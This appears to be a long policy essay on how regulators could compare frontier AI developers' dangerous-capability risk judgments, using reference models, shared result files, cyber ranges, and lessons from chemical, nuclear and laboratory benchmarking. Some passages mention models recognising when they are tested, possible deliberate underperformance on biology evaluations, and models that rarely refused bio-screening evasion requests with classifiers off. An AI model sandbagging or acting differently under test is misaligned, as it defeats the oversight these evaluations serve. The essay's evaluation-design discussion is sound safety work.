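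**Safeguards.** Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asked for help with evading biological screening. An early version with OpenAI's external classifiers switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

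So the same model could look almost completely compliant or completely safe on this test, depending on which version the tester had. The Basel Committee avoided a similar problem by telling banks to assume an unsecured loan. AI developers have no such convention. Anthropic bases its judgment on Mythos, though most customers get Fable. Meta reports the risk both before and after safeguards, and comparing its "moderate or lower" with OpenAI's "High" would mean comparing a model with safeguards to one without them.

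Test conditions can differ even within a single document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, without the company's production safeguards. It also reports tests of how the model treats users under 18, with the relevant protections in place. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but a regulator would have to check the conditions of each test.

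**Elicitation.** A model scores zero on any question it refuses, even if it knows the answer, so testers have to remove the refusals to measure its biological ability. OpenAI let SecureBio use an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. Developers also choose their own tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, lists more than ten for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus in its table *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). They include a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, probing by outside experts, and long virology tasks. A developer that relied on multiple-choice questions could reach a different conclusion about the same model.

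OpenAI and Anthropic found that their November models showed more signs of recognising when they were being tested, and Anthropic said this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High biological ability. Mowshowitz worried that the model might be deliberately underperforming, though he said this came more from a general concern than from these scores. If models differ in how often they recognise a test, equal effort by two developers will not reveal equal shares of their models' abilities.

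OpenAI "determined" that its model met High, and Anthropic judged its model to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Neither company gave a probability, so no one can calculate a median or a deviation from their judgments the way the Basel Committee did from banks' estimates.

Even one company's confidence is hard to follow over time. In its *Claude Fable 5* system card in June, Anthropic described its CB-2 judgment as "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September it had a more capable model but reported only "some uncertainty". Anthropic may have become more confident because of better evidence, or it may have chosen a milder phrase for the same degree of doubt.

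OpenAI's verbs vary too. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* says that OpenAI is "treating" three models as High for cyber and biology, but that none of them "reach" High for self-improvement. "Treating" can mean that a company is being cautious without having decided whether a model is High. OpenAI's two judgments of GPT-6 Astra raise the same problem. A 10% chance would be enough for "cannot rule out", the wording in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, but not for "meets". A regulator that recorded each statement as a yes or a no would lose this difference, and converting the words into percentages would be guesswork.

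Even without the other four differences, GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.1 would still be different models, and one may really be better at biology.

Developers carefully compare new models with their own earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts its risk case from the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic also saw no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5. This is a sensible way to assess a slightly weaker model, but any optimism in the first judgment carries over to the second. OpenAI also reports scores for earlier models beside those of its latest one, but warns that scores from older system cards are generally not directly comparable with these because its policies, datasets and grading methods have changed. An outsider therefore has little hope of comparing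 one company's scores with another's.

### What existing scorecards measure

Several organisations already rank AI developers, mostly by their policies and by how much they disclose. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of what the criteria require appeared in no framework. Almost no framework set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which helps to explain why the judgments in the system cards are also mostly in words.

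The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. Its researchers collect evidence on several dozen indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts uses the evidence to grade each company. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each received a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. In the December edition, OpenAI joined Anthropic at C+, Google DeepMind rose to a C, and the other five companies received grades in the D range.

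The index's table on dangerous-capability tests is the part most relevant to risk judgments. For biology and chemistry, the July version lists Anthropic as having a high level of detail, human and AI baselines, and a classification under the company's own framework. It lists a moderate level of detail for Google DeepMind and "None" for DeepSeek. In the November version, the Future of Life Institute also recorded whether companies had described their testing environment and elicitation. A regulator could use these entries to see which developers disclose enough for anyone to check their judgments.

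The table does not show whether those judgments are right. A developer could earn a high mark for describing ten tests in full and still interpret borderline results generously, while another could publish almost nothing and privately be quite pessimistic. The scorecards also depend on what companies publish. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, notes that the evidence most critical to a release decision can stay inside the company. Disclosure does make optimism easier to find later, since detailed claims are easier to test than vague ones, but a good mark for disclosure is a poor substitute for testing the claims.

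### One tester, several developers' models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies before or around their release. If AISI gives two models the same task in the same way, their scores can't differ because the companies chose different tests. Its tasks include *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into.

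In the spring of 2026, the institute tested models from two developers on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten initial attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be due to chance. But the result gives a regulator some reason to expect the two developers to judge their models' ability to attack such networks similarly, and to ask for an explanation if one is much less concerned than the other.

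A harder range called Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs on this range. GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 runs that an infrastructure fault did not cut short, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

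A setup error makes these results less impressive than they look. The models had no login details, but they began with more access to the internal network than the researchers intended. The test therefore measured what a model can do once it is partly inside, and the institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The institute also noted that a real attacker would first have to get in, overcome the developer's safeguards and monitoring, and avoid or outpace any security team on watch.

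The Zero Energy range clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it can't distinguish between two developers' models that both complete every run, even if one is much more capable. Cost gives some extra information, but prices also reflect what a company decides to charge. A regulator would need a series of ranges, with new ones added as models improve.

The main gap is that AISI's tests do not show how developers would judge risk from a score. They do not show how dangerous OpenAI would consider a model that completed 12 of 12 runs, or whether Anthropic would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

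### Developers testing each other

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to assessing the same case in the summer of 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published their findings that August.

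Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

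Neither company's assessment simply favored its own models. Anthropic had an interest in finding its competitor's models worse than its own, but it reported that some were not. This is mild evidence that developers can assess a neutral or rival model fairly, though each company knew the other would publish too, which gave both a reason to be careful.

The exercise covered how models behave, such as whether they cooperate with misuse or deceive users, but not whether they had crossed a threshold for biological, cyber or AI research capability. Each company also knew its own models better and chose its own tests, so the two companies' results for Claude came from different methods. Neither company gave an overall risk judgment of the other's models to compare with the developer's own. OpenAI could, for example, have stated how likely it thought Claude Opus 4 was to be able to help a novice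 make a known biological weapon. Readers could then have compared that with the judgment of Anthropic, which had activated stricter safeguards for the model because it could not rule this out.

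## What could every developer be asked to assess?

A regulator could ask for the overall risk judgments that OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their 2025 exercise, but it would first have to choose a reference case for every developer to assess. The choice matters because optimism can enter at either of the two stages in which developers judge risk. They first test the model, which includes choosing the tests and eliciting the model's full ability, and then decide how much risk the results imply.

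Four kinds of reference case cover these stages differently:

| Reference case | Tests how developers run tests | Tests how developers read results | Is the right answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight or retired model | Yes | Yes, but mixed with testing | No |
| A fixed file of test results | No | Yes, on its own | No |
| A model with a planted ability | Yes | Only in part | Yes, for the planted ability |
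| A rival's current model | Yes | Yes, but mixed with testing | No |

### One model for everybody

The simplest option is a *reference model*, an actual AI model that every developer assesses using its usual process. An open-weight model works well because its maker has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. Each developer can also train away the model's refusals without asking the maker for a special version. A developer's retired model could also work if the others got enough access, but its maker would start out knowing much more about how to test it.

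A shared model exercises the whole process, so a gap between two judgments doesn't show which stage caused it. Suppose developer A puts the chance of some harm at 1% and developer B puts it at 6%. A may have brought out less of the model's ability, or it may have read similar scores more kindly. The regulator can find out by asking each company to judge from the other's test results as well. With invented figures, the answers might be:

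| Evidence | A's judgment | B's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A's test results | 1% | 2% |
| B's test results | 3% | 6% |

Both companies estimate three times as much risk from B's results as from A's. Given the same results, B estimates twice as much risk as A. Differences in testing therefore account for more of the sixfold gap than differences in interpretation. The Basel Committee did something similar when it gave all the banks the same probability of default (PD) but let them keep their own estimates of loss given default (LGD). Real answers would be less tidy, but the regulator could use even rough ones to decide whether to examine a company's testing or its reasoning.

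If people have used a public model for two years without a known disaster, developers may also judge it safe based on that record and barely consult their own tests. They can look up others' conclusions about it too.

### A fixed file of results

A regulator that mainly wants to compare how developers interpret evidence does not need to give them the model. It can give every developer the same file of test results, with a description of how the testers obtained them, and ask what risk the results imply. Any difference in the answers must then come from how the developers interpret the evidence.

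*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and finds that the frameworks often leave implicit how test results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm. Asking every company to assess a fixed file would let a regulator see how each one makes this translation.

The cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra would be a good set of evidence for every developer to assess, because the results from the UK institute's range and Irregular's hardest challenges support different conclusions. A regulator could remove the names and ask the other developers whether the evidence meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, though some of them would probably still recognise the model.

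Whoever compiles the file strongly influences the answers. For example, a file containing only the result of Anthropic's staff survey would have hidden the weaknesses that METR found in the survey. So the file needs raw material as well as scores. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is a useful guide to what the file should contain. Before putting a model on the market, developers that sign the Code must send the European AI Office a report with all the test results relevant to understanding the model's risks, an explanation of how they ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It therefore receives most of what a fixed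 file requires, though it would have to deal with the confidential parts.

A company could still read other people's results soberly and test its own models half-heartedly. A fixed file would not catch that.

### A model with a planted ability

To catch weak testing, the regulator can ask developers to assess a model whose ability it already knows. It might invent a programming language, then train a model to exploit flaws in programs written in that language, but only in response to certain kinds of prompt. If a developer reports that the model lacks this skill, the regulator knows the developer failed to elicit it, even if every other developer failed too.

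The regulator would have to mix in some unaltered models. Otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by reporting a hidden ability every time. If five of ten models have a planted ability, a developer that finds four and raises one false alarm has done much better than one that flags all ten.

The regulator knows that the model has the planted skill but not how likely such a skill is to lead to a catastrophe, so it can't grade a developer's final risk judgment in the same way. A planted skill may also be easier or harder to find than one that emerges in ordinary training. A developer that finds 80% of the planted skills will not necessarily find 80% of the dangerous skills in its own models, particularly if it searches harder when it knows that a skill may have been planted.

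### A rival's current model

If developers assess each other's newest models, the regulator gets judgments about the risks that matter now and can compare them with each developer's assessment of its own model. With five developers and one model each, there would be 20 outside judgments and five in-house ones.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes some practical difficulties of testing another developer's models. Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model was incompatible with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. Anthropic also could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning. Partly for these reasons, and partly because it had more access to and experience with its own models, it sought broad impressions rather than precise numerical comparisons. Its automated tester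 started from 250 prompts that Bowman and colleagues call "fairly arbitrary", so average scores were not meaningful in absolute terms, although clear differences between models generally were.

Competitors also have their own interests. A company could exaggerate a rival's risk to delay a launch, or understate it if that rival will assess the company next. Either would make the outside judgments a poor standard for checking the developer's own.

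The two companies have considered testing each other's models again. In *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, Rai (2026) writes that under the proposed terms, each company would get access to the other's commercial models and would not keep the data. Rai treated the negotiations as continuing on 22 September 2026, but two days later Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contract stage. Even if the companies revive it, limiting the deal to commercial models would mean that each assessment starts after the developer has decided to release the model.

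A regulator starting from nothing would do best with a shared open-weight model and a fixed file, because these require the least cooperation between competitors and together cover both stages. It could add planted abilities once it had the staff to build them.

### Specimen conditions for a cyber case

Giving everybody the same model is not enough. One developer might imagine a teenager using it and another a professional gang. The regulator also has to set *reference conditions*, the fixed assumptions under which developers assess the case. For a cyber case they might look like this:

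| Item | Specimen condition |
|---|---|
| Reference model | One exact version of a named open-weight model |
| Threat actor | Ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who have decided to attack, and who have attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target |
| Resources | €1 million, including computing costs |
| Tools | Internet access, ordinary security software and one specified program that lets the model act on its own; no other AI model |
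| Safeguards | None |
| Elicitation budget | Four testers for 20 working days, €200,000 of computing, further training allowed, ten attempts per task |
| Period | Six months |
| Harm level | At least 100,000 customers of a regional electricity distributor lose power for 24 hours |
| Answer | The probability that the attack succeeds, with a low and a high figure, both with the model and without it |

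The description of the attackers and their budget follows a definition in the European Code. The Code uses it to describe outsiders who might try to break into a developer's own systems, but it is precise enough to use here. Every developer must assess attackers with the same skill, because a model that greatly helps a novice may add little to what a professional can do. The case must also state that the attackers have decided to attack. Otherwise each developer would have to guess how many such groups exist, and a company that expected ten attempts a year would report about ten times the annual risk of a company that expected one, even if they agreed about the model.

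Attackers with more money or time can make more attempts. If an attack had a 5% chance of succeeding each month, independently of other months, it would have a 26% chance over six months and a 46% chance over a year. Tools matter because a model that can run commands can do work that a chatbot can only describe. The conditions exclude other AI models because the attackers could otherwise use a better one, and the answer would no longer be about the reference model.

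Safeguards can change a result completely, as they did in SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Setting them to "none" gives every developer the same starting point and is realistic for an open-weight model. A regulator interested in safeguards could ask a second question that specifies which ones are switched on.

The elicitation budget affects the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records how developers describe their elicitation, including flexible limits on how long a model can work in cyber tests and the use of pass@5 in tests for biological and related weapons. Under pass@5, a model passes a task if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would pass 67% of the time if the attempts were independent, so two developers could report 20% and 67% for the same ability. The specimen's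 20 working days come from the European Code, which gives that as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

A drawback of a fixed budget is that it hides how much effort each developer would normally make. A company's optimism may lie in deciding that a week of testing is enough. The regulator could therefore ask for two answers, one under the fixed budget and one under the company's normal practice. A large difference would suggest that the company usually stops testing too early.

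The harm level needs numbers because "serious disruption" could mean an hour without power in one town or a week without it across a region. The answer also needs a set form, because two developers could both comply with the Code and still submit estimates in forms too different to compare. The Code's examples of acceptable risk estimates include a single word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and ranges of percentages and euros.

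Developers should also give the probability without the model. Two companies might both say that the attack has a 10% chance of success with the model. If one thinks the group would have had a 9% chance anyway and the other thinks 2%, they disagree sharply about how dangerous the model is. Finally, the low and high figures need a definition. They could mark the range in which the developer is 90% confident that its estimate would fall after six more months of testing. A company that answers "5%, between 4% and 6%" is claiming to know far more than one that answers "5%, between 0.5% and 30%", which allows for a large error.

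### What a "safe reference model" means in Europe

The European Code also uses reference models, but for a different purpose. Under the Code, a developer can classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. The developer then doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

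A safe reference model must meet three conditions. It must either have come to market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. And there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then closely resemble the reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may, however, disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk. There must be no known difference in design or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. Where information is uncertain, the developer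 must allow a wide enough safety margin.

A developer using this rule takes the old model's safety as settled and compares the new model with it. A regulator calibrating assessors would use the reference model to learn about the developers, without taking anything about the model as settled. The choice of model also differs. The Code presumes that a developer has sufficient knowledge of its own models, or of other models for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters, so a rival's closed model would rarely qualify. Five developers could easily have five different safe reference models, each resting on its maker's own judgment. A model from before July 2025 may never have gone through the Code's assessment.

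The AI Office could still connect the two uses by asking several developers to assess a model that one of them relies on as a safe reference. If the others judged it to be much riskier than its maker had, the exemption would look poorly justified. A developer whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or complete the work the exemption let it skip. Results about assessors could also inform the safety margin, which the Code says must account for uncertainties in risk assessment, with the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example.

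### Common report formats

Other published proposals would standardise what developers report. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a single format for reporting the risks of models that a company uses internally, often for weeks or months before release. They designed it to satisfy California's and New York's laws as well as the European Code, because developers otherwise have wide discretion over what to include. It covers two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals it. For each threat, the company reports on means, motive and opportunity. Evidence about a model's motive includes records of actual misbehaviour and "honeypot" tests, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Delaney and colleagues say a template would make it possible to compare companies.

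METR (2025) published a free template for a safety framework under the Code, with example wording and a section on "similarly safe or safer" models. In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards tie every threshold to severity and likelihood and make the levels consistent enough to compare.

These proposals would make system cards easier to compare. If every report stated the safeguards in place and gave a likelihood in the same units, a regulator would spend much less time working out what each company meant. But each company would still be assessing its own models, so a low figure could mean that the model is safe or that the company judged it leniently. The formats would be most useful alongside a common case that every developer assesses, because developers could then answer in a form they already used.

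### Would the answers reflect real practice?

A developer that knows the regulator is watching may give the reference case to its best staff and judge it more strictly than its own products. Bank supervisors accepted estimates only for real exposures, which partly avoided this problem because banks were already using those estimates to set their capital.

That rule does not carry over well. An AI developer normally has no standing risk judgment about a model it did not build, so it would make one only because the regulator asked, and none of its revenue would depend on the answer. The Code contains one partial equivalent. It exempts developers from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A company that claims this exemption must assess the open-weight model to support its claim, and a regulator could compare such claims. However, the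 claims concern relative capability, and the incentive is reversed, because the company gains by rating the open-weight model highly.

It would be more practical to require the developer to use the same staff, tests and approval steps as in its last launch, and to submit the records of both assessments so that a reviewer can look for differences. The developer would still take some extra care, which would make a clean result less reassuring. But if its risk estimates were unusually low despite that care, it would still need to explain why.

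Assessing an older model can show how a developer tests and reads evidence, even though the results may reveal little about the risks of new models. The case has to be difficult, because everyone will agree about a plainly harmless model, just as the banks' default probabilities for solid borrowers left little room for disagreement. The regulator should choose models whose results are ambiguous and replace them regularly. Even then, a developer that assesses familiar abilities well could miss a new kind, or could be fooled by a newer model that recognises tests. Files of recent results would help with the first problem more than the second.

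Developers can fairly say that they know their own models best, and Anthropic's caution about comparing its models with OpenAI's supports this claim. That advantage matters most in running tests, and much less in reading a fixed file that gives everyone the same information. Knowing a model better should also help its maker bring out more of its ability than outsiders can. If makers repeatedly judged their own models less risky than rivals with less access did, with everyone assuming no safeguards, better knowledge would therefore be a weak explanation, though a maker might still know of a real limitation that the rivals had missed.

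Outside evaluators are also gaining some of the knowledge that developers have of their own models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that can include access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. METR will therefore have inside access at both companies, but its work at OpenAI concerns alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it will not automatically produce comparable judgments about other risks, such as cyberattacks. Still, this access could let METR assess one model from each company under the same reference conditions, without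 either company opening its systems to a competitor.

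## What happens when expert teams assess the same hazard?

If METR assessed one model from each of two companies, a regulator would still not know how much honest assessors usually disagree. Some evidence comes from engineering, where European researchers since the 1980s have repeatedly asked several expert teams to estimate the risks of the same chemical plant or nuclear system. Most teams had nothing to gain from a low estimate.

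### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams analysed a plant that stored toxic liquid ammonia, as part of an EU project called ASSURANCE. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and pipes and unloading points for ships and trucks. The teams included the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the University of Bologna, but not the plant's owner. *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results.

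All the teams received the same documents, could visit the site and saw the answers to each other's questions. Each team then used its own methods to assess the same list of accidents. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The seventh instead counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each one.

For the median accident on the list, the highest estimate in the first round was about 150 times the lowest. The organisers then looked for the causes of the differences, fixed some of the assumptions and asked for new estimates. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates, in events per million years, for five of the 11 accidents.

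| Accident | First round | Highest ÷ lowest | Second round | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 0.02 to 400 | 20,000 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 6 |
| The 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 5 to 210 | 42 | 0.18 to 4.6 | 26 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 to 5,800 | 1,400 | 13 to 8,000 | 620 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 0.15 to 3,700 | 25,000 | 0.15 to 2,100 | 14,000 |
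| A truck's tank ruptures | 0.0015 to 0.23 | 150 | 0.0015 to 4.7 | 3,100 |

Some of the first-round disagreement reflected how much pipe the teams counted more than how they judged the risk. To estimate how often a pipe fails, an analyst multiplies a failure rate per metre by the length of the pipe and the fraction of the year it is in use. For the feed pipe, two teams used almost the same rate, about one failure a year for every 10,000 km. One team counted 50 metres of pipe and estimated 5 failures per million years, while the other counted 966 metres and estimated 95. When the organisers told everyone to assume 10 metres, both teams estimated 0.9 failures per million years.

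The organisers also fixed how many hours a year certain pipes were in use and how many deliveries arrived. For the 10-inch pipe, one team had assumed 20 hours of use a year, while others had assumed continuous use. Lauridsen and colleagues blame such differences partly on the exercise itself, because the common accidents were described ambiguously and plant staff had little involvement.

Other causes of the differences remained after the organisers fixed these inputs. The teams took failure rates from different databases, or chose different rates from the same one. Some considered only mechanical failure, while others also considered overpressure or damage from outside. The teams also disagreed about how much protection the refrigerated tank's double wall gave.

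### Did the second round bring the teams closer to the truth?

For the median accident, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from about 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. In their figures, however, the highest estimate was still more than 100 times the lowest for the ship's unloading arm, the truck's tank and the rupture of a ship's tank. The spread for the truck's tank had widened because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

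Giving the teams the same assumptions worked best for pipes, where length and hours of use had caused much of the disagreement. But the new estimates for the feed pipe were all lower than the lowest old one because the teams were now assessing a shorter pipe, not because they had learned anything new about how often pipes fail. Three of the six teams gave exactly the same answer after starting from nearly identical failure rates, so if those rates were wrong, all three answers were wrong too.

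The team with the outlying estimate for the truck's unloading arm may have been the most thorough. It considered four ways for the connection to fail: the arm could break, the truck could move, a flange (the joint between two pipes) could be defective, or someone could connect it badly. Published data existed only for the broken arm, so the team had to guess the rest, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic compared with the others. The remaining estimates differ by a factor of 40. But the organisers had no accident record for this plant that could show whether the outlier was wrong, and excluding it would also have excluded the team's concern about moving trucks.

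An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose four developers assess only whether a model can write malicious code, while a fifth also considers whether it can talk an employee into revealing a password. The fifth would probably report a higher risk and look like an outlier. The regulator should find out what each developer included in its assessment before treating the peer median as a sensible answer.

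### What the words meant

The teams also calculated how far a dangerous cloud of ammonia would spread. For a "catastrophic rupture" of one of the pressurised tanks in still weather, their estimates of the distance at which the concentration could kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A town planner who relied on the highest estimate would have kept houses more than six times as far away as one who relied on the lowest.

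Some of the disagreement arose because teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently, particularly for the refrigerated tank, and so did competent calculations of different accidents. Some teams assumed that the entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid. One team assumed that 40% of the roof failed.

Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty by their importance to the calculated risk. They gave the definition of the scenario five stars, more than any other factor, and the analysts' caution or judgment three. These ratings are the organisers' opinion, and the two factors overlap, since an analyst has to use judgment to interpret a vague scenario. They still suggest that a regulator comparing AI developers' risk estimates should check whether its own question was clear before it attributes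 differences to the developers.

Careful drafting helps, but the ASSURANCE organisers discovered several ambiguities only after they had seen the first answers. A regulator could therefore run a trial round in which developers explain how they understood the case, then clarify the reference conditions and ask again. It should keep both sets of answers, because only the first would show whether a developer habitually chose the mildest reading.

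The teams agreed more about how the risks ranked, much as banks agreed more about which borrowers were risky than about how risky they were. All six teams that gave frequencies put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. The seventh team counted the barriers against the rupture without estimating how strong each one was, and put it among the most likely because a single failure could cause it. An AI developer that considers an accident unlikely because three safeguards would have to fail would have the same problem if those safeguards were weak or tended to fail together.

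### Nuclear plants and the value of a measured answer

By 1991, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, had organised four benchmark exercises, according to *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991). They covered the reliability of systems, common-cause failures (in which safeguards fail together), human error, and the sequences of events that lead to an accident.

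A common-cause failure disables several supposedly independent parts at once, as when a technician makes the same mistake on every backup pump. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams analysed such failures in the auxiliary water supply of Germany's Grohnde reactor. Honest analysts could overestimate the risk. A participant's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns of two errors that produce extremely pessimistic results when analysts apply data from one system to another with a different number of backups. The Ispra researchers hoped to develop consensus procedures eventually, though these could have encouraged the herd behaviour that the EU's banking rules try to prevent.

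Lauridsen and colleagues recall an early exercise on system reliability that showed how little experts appreciated their own uncertainty. The error range each team gave for its estimate was significantly narrower than the range of estimates across teams. If AI developers behave similarly, a regulator will often find that one developer's range excludes another's best estimate. The regulator should take this as a sign that the ranges are too narrow, not as proof that either developer is biased.

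None of these comparisons could show which team was right. For human error, an international study overseen by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was able to check. Teams of analysts predicted how real operating crews would respond to staged accidents in a simulated nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did.

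Thirteen teams took part, using 13 methods. According to the NRC, the teams had to assess 13 operator actions, nine in accidents where a steam generator tube ruptures and four in accidents where the steam generators lose their water supply. Every team received the same description of the scenarios, procedures, simulator and crews, and saw all the questions and answers. According to an NRC report on the first phase, an independent group of experts then compared each team's predictions with the crews' performance.

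The predictions were often far off. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, which summarises the study, reports a spread of nearly three orders of magnitude. Predictions were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another, so no single correction would have fixed them. The summary attributes differences in how deep the analyses went largely to the analysts' knowledge and experience, and to a lack of clear guidance on how to apply the methods.

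Almost every team used a different method, so the organisers could not easily tell a poor method from a poor analyst. The NRC then sponsored a second study, with crews in an American simulator, to address the limitations of the first. This time, two teams used each of several methods, so the researchers could also compare analysts who had used the same method. An AI regulator could similarly ask two groups within one company to assess a case separately. If they disagreed as much as two companies did, the regulator would have little reason to attribute the difference between the companies to company policy.

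Simulators can measure only fairly common failures. If 20 crews attempt an action that fails once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 98% chance that none of them will fail. A prediction of one in 1,000 and a prediction of one in a million would then look equally good. AI testing has the same limit. A regulator can ask developers to predict how often a model will complete an attack on a simulated network, then run the attack repeatedly and count the successes. It can't test predictions of a catastrophe this way, so it would have to assume that developers who predict the measurable steps well are also better at judging the rest.

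Researchers have since tested part of the ammonia problem against measurements too. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes a 2021–2024 exercise in which 21 teams simulated releases from experiments in the 1980s and 1990s. Sensors had recorded ammonia concentrations downwind, so the organisers could tell whether a model's results were wrong or only different from the other models' results.

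### How laboratories are scored

Laboratories routinely make such comparisons through *proficiency testing*. An organiser sends portions of the same material, such as water containing lead, to many laboratories. Each laboratory tests its portion and reports a result, which the organiser compares with an *assigned value*, the organiser's best estimate of the true amount.

The organiser can establish this value independently by adding a weighed quantity of lead to pure water, using a certified reference material, or having a specialist laboratory measure the sample with a more accurate method. When none of these is practical, it can calculate a consensus value from the participants' results, usually a median or an average that gives little weight to extreme results.

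A laboratory's score, called a *z-score*, is

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

Here σ (sigma) is a standard deviation that the organiser chooses, ideally in advance, to reflect how accurate the measurements need to be. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score of 3 or more in either direction means something has gone wrong, and a score between these ranges is a warning.

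Suppose the water contains 50 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 5. Most laboratories use a method that loses some of the lead, so they report about 38. One uses a better method and reports 50.

| Laboratory's result | z-score against the known value of 50 | z-score against the consensus of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | +2.4 |

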